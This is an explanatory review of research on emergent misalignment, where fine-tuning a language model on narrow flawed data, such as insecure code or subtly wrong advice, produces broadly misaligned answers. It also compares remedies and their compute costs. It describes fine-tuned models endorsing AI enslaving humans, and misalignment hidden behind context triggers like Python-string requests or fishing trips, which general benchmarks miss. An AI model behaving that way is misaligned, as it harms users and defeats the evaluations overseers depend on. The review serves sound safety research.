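A model can keep its abilities and still behave worse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none, while GPT-4.1 fine-tuned the same way gave them about 50% of the time. The team first reported this effect, which it calls emergent misalignment, in February 2025.

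Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The model therefore seemed to learn both how to write the flaws and what kind of assistant would slip them into someone's program. The effect also appeared in a base model, so safety training is not the cause.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the finding to wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This matters for factual training because a carelessly built dataset is more likely to contain subtle errors than absurd ones. However, every training answer in these experiments was wrong.

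Later research has made the effect look more predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 user prompts lay from the harmful training prompts in a model's internal state before fine-tuning. The nearer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73. Training content presented as requests for code produced about half as much misalignment as the same content presented as requests for advice.

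The effect is also less widespread than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Other teams have produced it in much smaller models, usually by training them on bad advice, so the type of data may partly explain the disagreement.

Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Betley and colleagues saw misalignment grow while the model was still improving at its task, and doubted that early stopping would help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that most models mastered the task before becoming misaligned, so stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance.

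### Which remedies work?

**Mixing in ordinary data** has the most support. Google DeepMind found that mixing its synthetic conversations with the model's usual SFT data helped a lot. Training on the synthetic conversations alone after the usual SFT was much more likely to cause strange behaviour. Baines and colleagues mixed their documents with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining text, which they describe as standard practice. Tice and colleagues did the same in their final billion tokens. Neither experiment shows how much ordinary text is enough.

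Adding ordinary data does not cancel the effect of harmful data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but the rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-string prompts was still 22.3%. Fine-tuning afterwards on 10,000 good conversations did not fully remove the problem.

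In another test, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes for other dishes. The model's TruthfulQA score did not fall, and the model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, which a general benchmark would not have shown.

The evidence for **keeping a next-token term** is weaker than PretrainRL suggests. Liu and colleagues found that the term raised factual accuracy, but they ran the general benchmarks only with it included. The term also covers only the facts being taught, so it does not directly protect mathematics or reasoning. Google DeepMind also had trouble with plain DPO, which made the rejected answers extremely unlikely without making the preferred ones more likely. A bounded version of the loss fixed this but was harder to tune and not consistently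 better than SFT.

Penalizing a model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier version, as in Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, protects old abilities more directly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes research in which a similar penalty let a model learn a narrow fault without becoming broadly misaligned.

Using fewer documents reduced the loss of general ability in Tice and colleagues' experiments. With 500 million tokens of documents at the end of training, the average score fell by about 2 points, compared with more than 4 when the documents were included throughout. The two models behaved equally well with a system prompt. The size of each update also matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

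**Starting from a base model** seemed to help Google DeepMind, because midtraining could not erase chat and tool skills that the model had not yet learned, but the team did not test this separately from its other changes. As a shortcut, Baines and colleagues midtrained the base version of one model, then added the resulting change in weights to the public instruction-tuned version. However, Harmon and colleagues did not reliably reduce forgetting when they averaged the weights of models from before and after a stage of training. Starting from a base model also does not protect against harmful examples. In one comparison, Betley and colleagues found more misalignment after training a base model on insecure code than after training its instruction-tuned version.

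**Checking the data for patterns** can catch an unwanted habit before training. Google DeepMind had a model read batches of synthetic conversations, list recurring features and count them in a larger sample. Deleting examples only partly removed a habit. After the team dropped every conversation that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise, 41% of the trained model's answers still opened that way, down from 52%.

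Repairing a model afterwards may be quick, but the repair is hard to verify. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o recovered from insecure-code training within 35 steps on secure code or correct health advice. The researchers suspected that the health advice mainly suppressed the problem. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a similarly fast recovery depended largely on the length of the training answers. Once the answers were of similar length, the model could become misaligned again.

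### The price compared with post-training

Early training does not clearly preserve general ability better than post-training. Harmon and colleagues cite a study in which SFT followed by preference training lowered MMLU scores by about 2%. Tice and colleagues' late documents lowered scores on the same test by 6 points, in addition to any loss from their post-training. The models and data differ too much for a close comparison. Kaplan and colleagues' penalty preserved most of a model's factual knowledge during fine-tuning. PretrainRL raised factual accuracy almost as much in an instruction-tuned model as in a base model, but Liu and colleagues did not report whether the instruction-tuned model lost more general ability.

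Training on the documents takes little extra compute. Tice and colleagues' full runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours for 550 billion tokens, or about 36 GPU-hours per billion. At that rate, their 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents added about 200 GPU-hours, and the version with a final billion tokens added 36. SFT on 4 billion tokens would take about 145. These figures exclude writing the documents.

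PretrainRL needs about 13 times as much computation per fact as training on the right answer once. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running the frozen reference model takes about two more. With five pairs of answers for each question, the total is 5 × 2 × 8 = 80 operations, compared with 6 for the single right answer. Eight GPUs were enough because the dataset is so small, but the same increase would be prohibitive across a whole pretraining corpus. Using a judge model takes far more computation still.

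Finding a safe amount of repetition can take more compute than using it. Lv and colleagues' experiments took over 2,000 hours on 128 GPUs, or at least 256,000 GPU-hours, to study repetition in models of at most 3 billion parameters.
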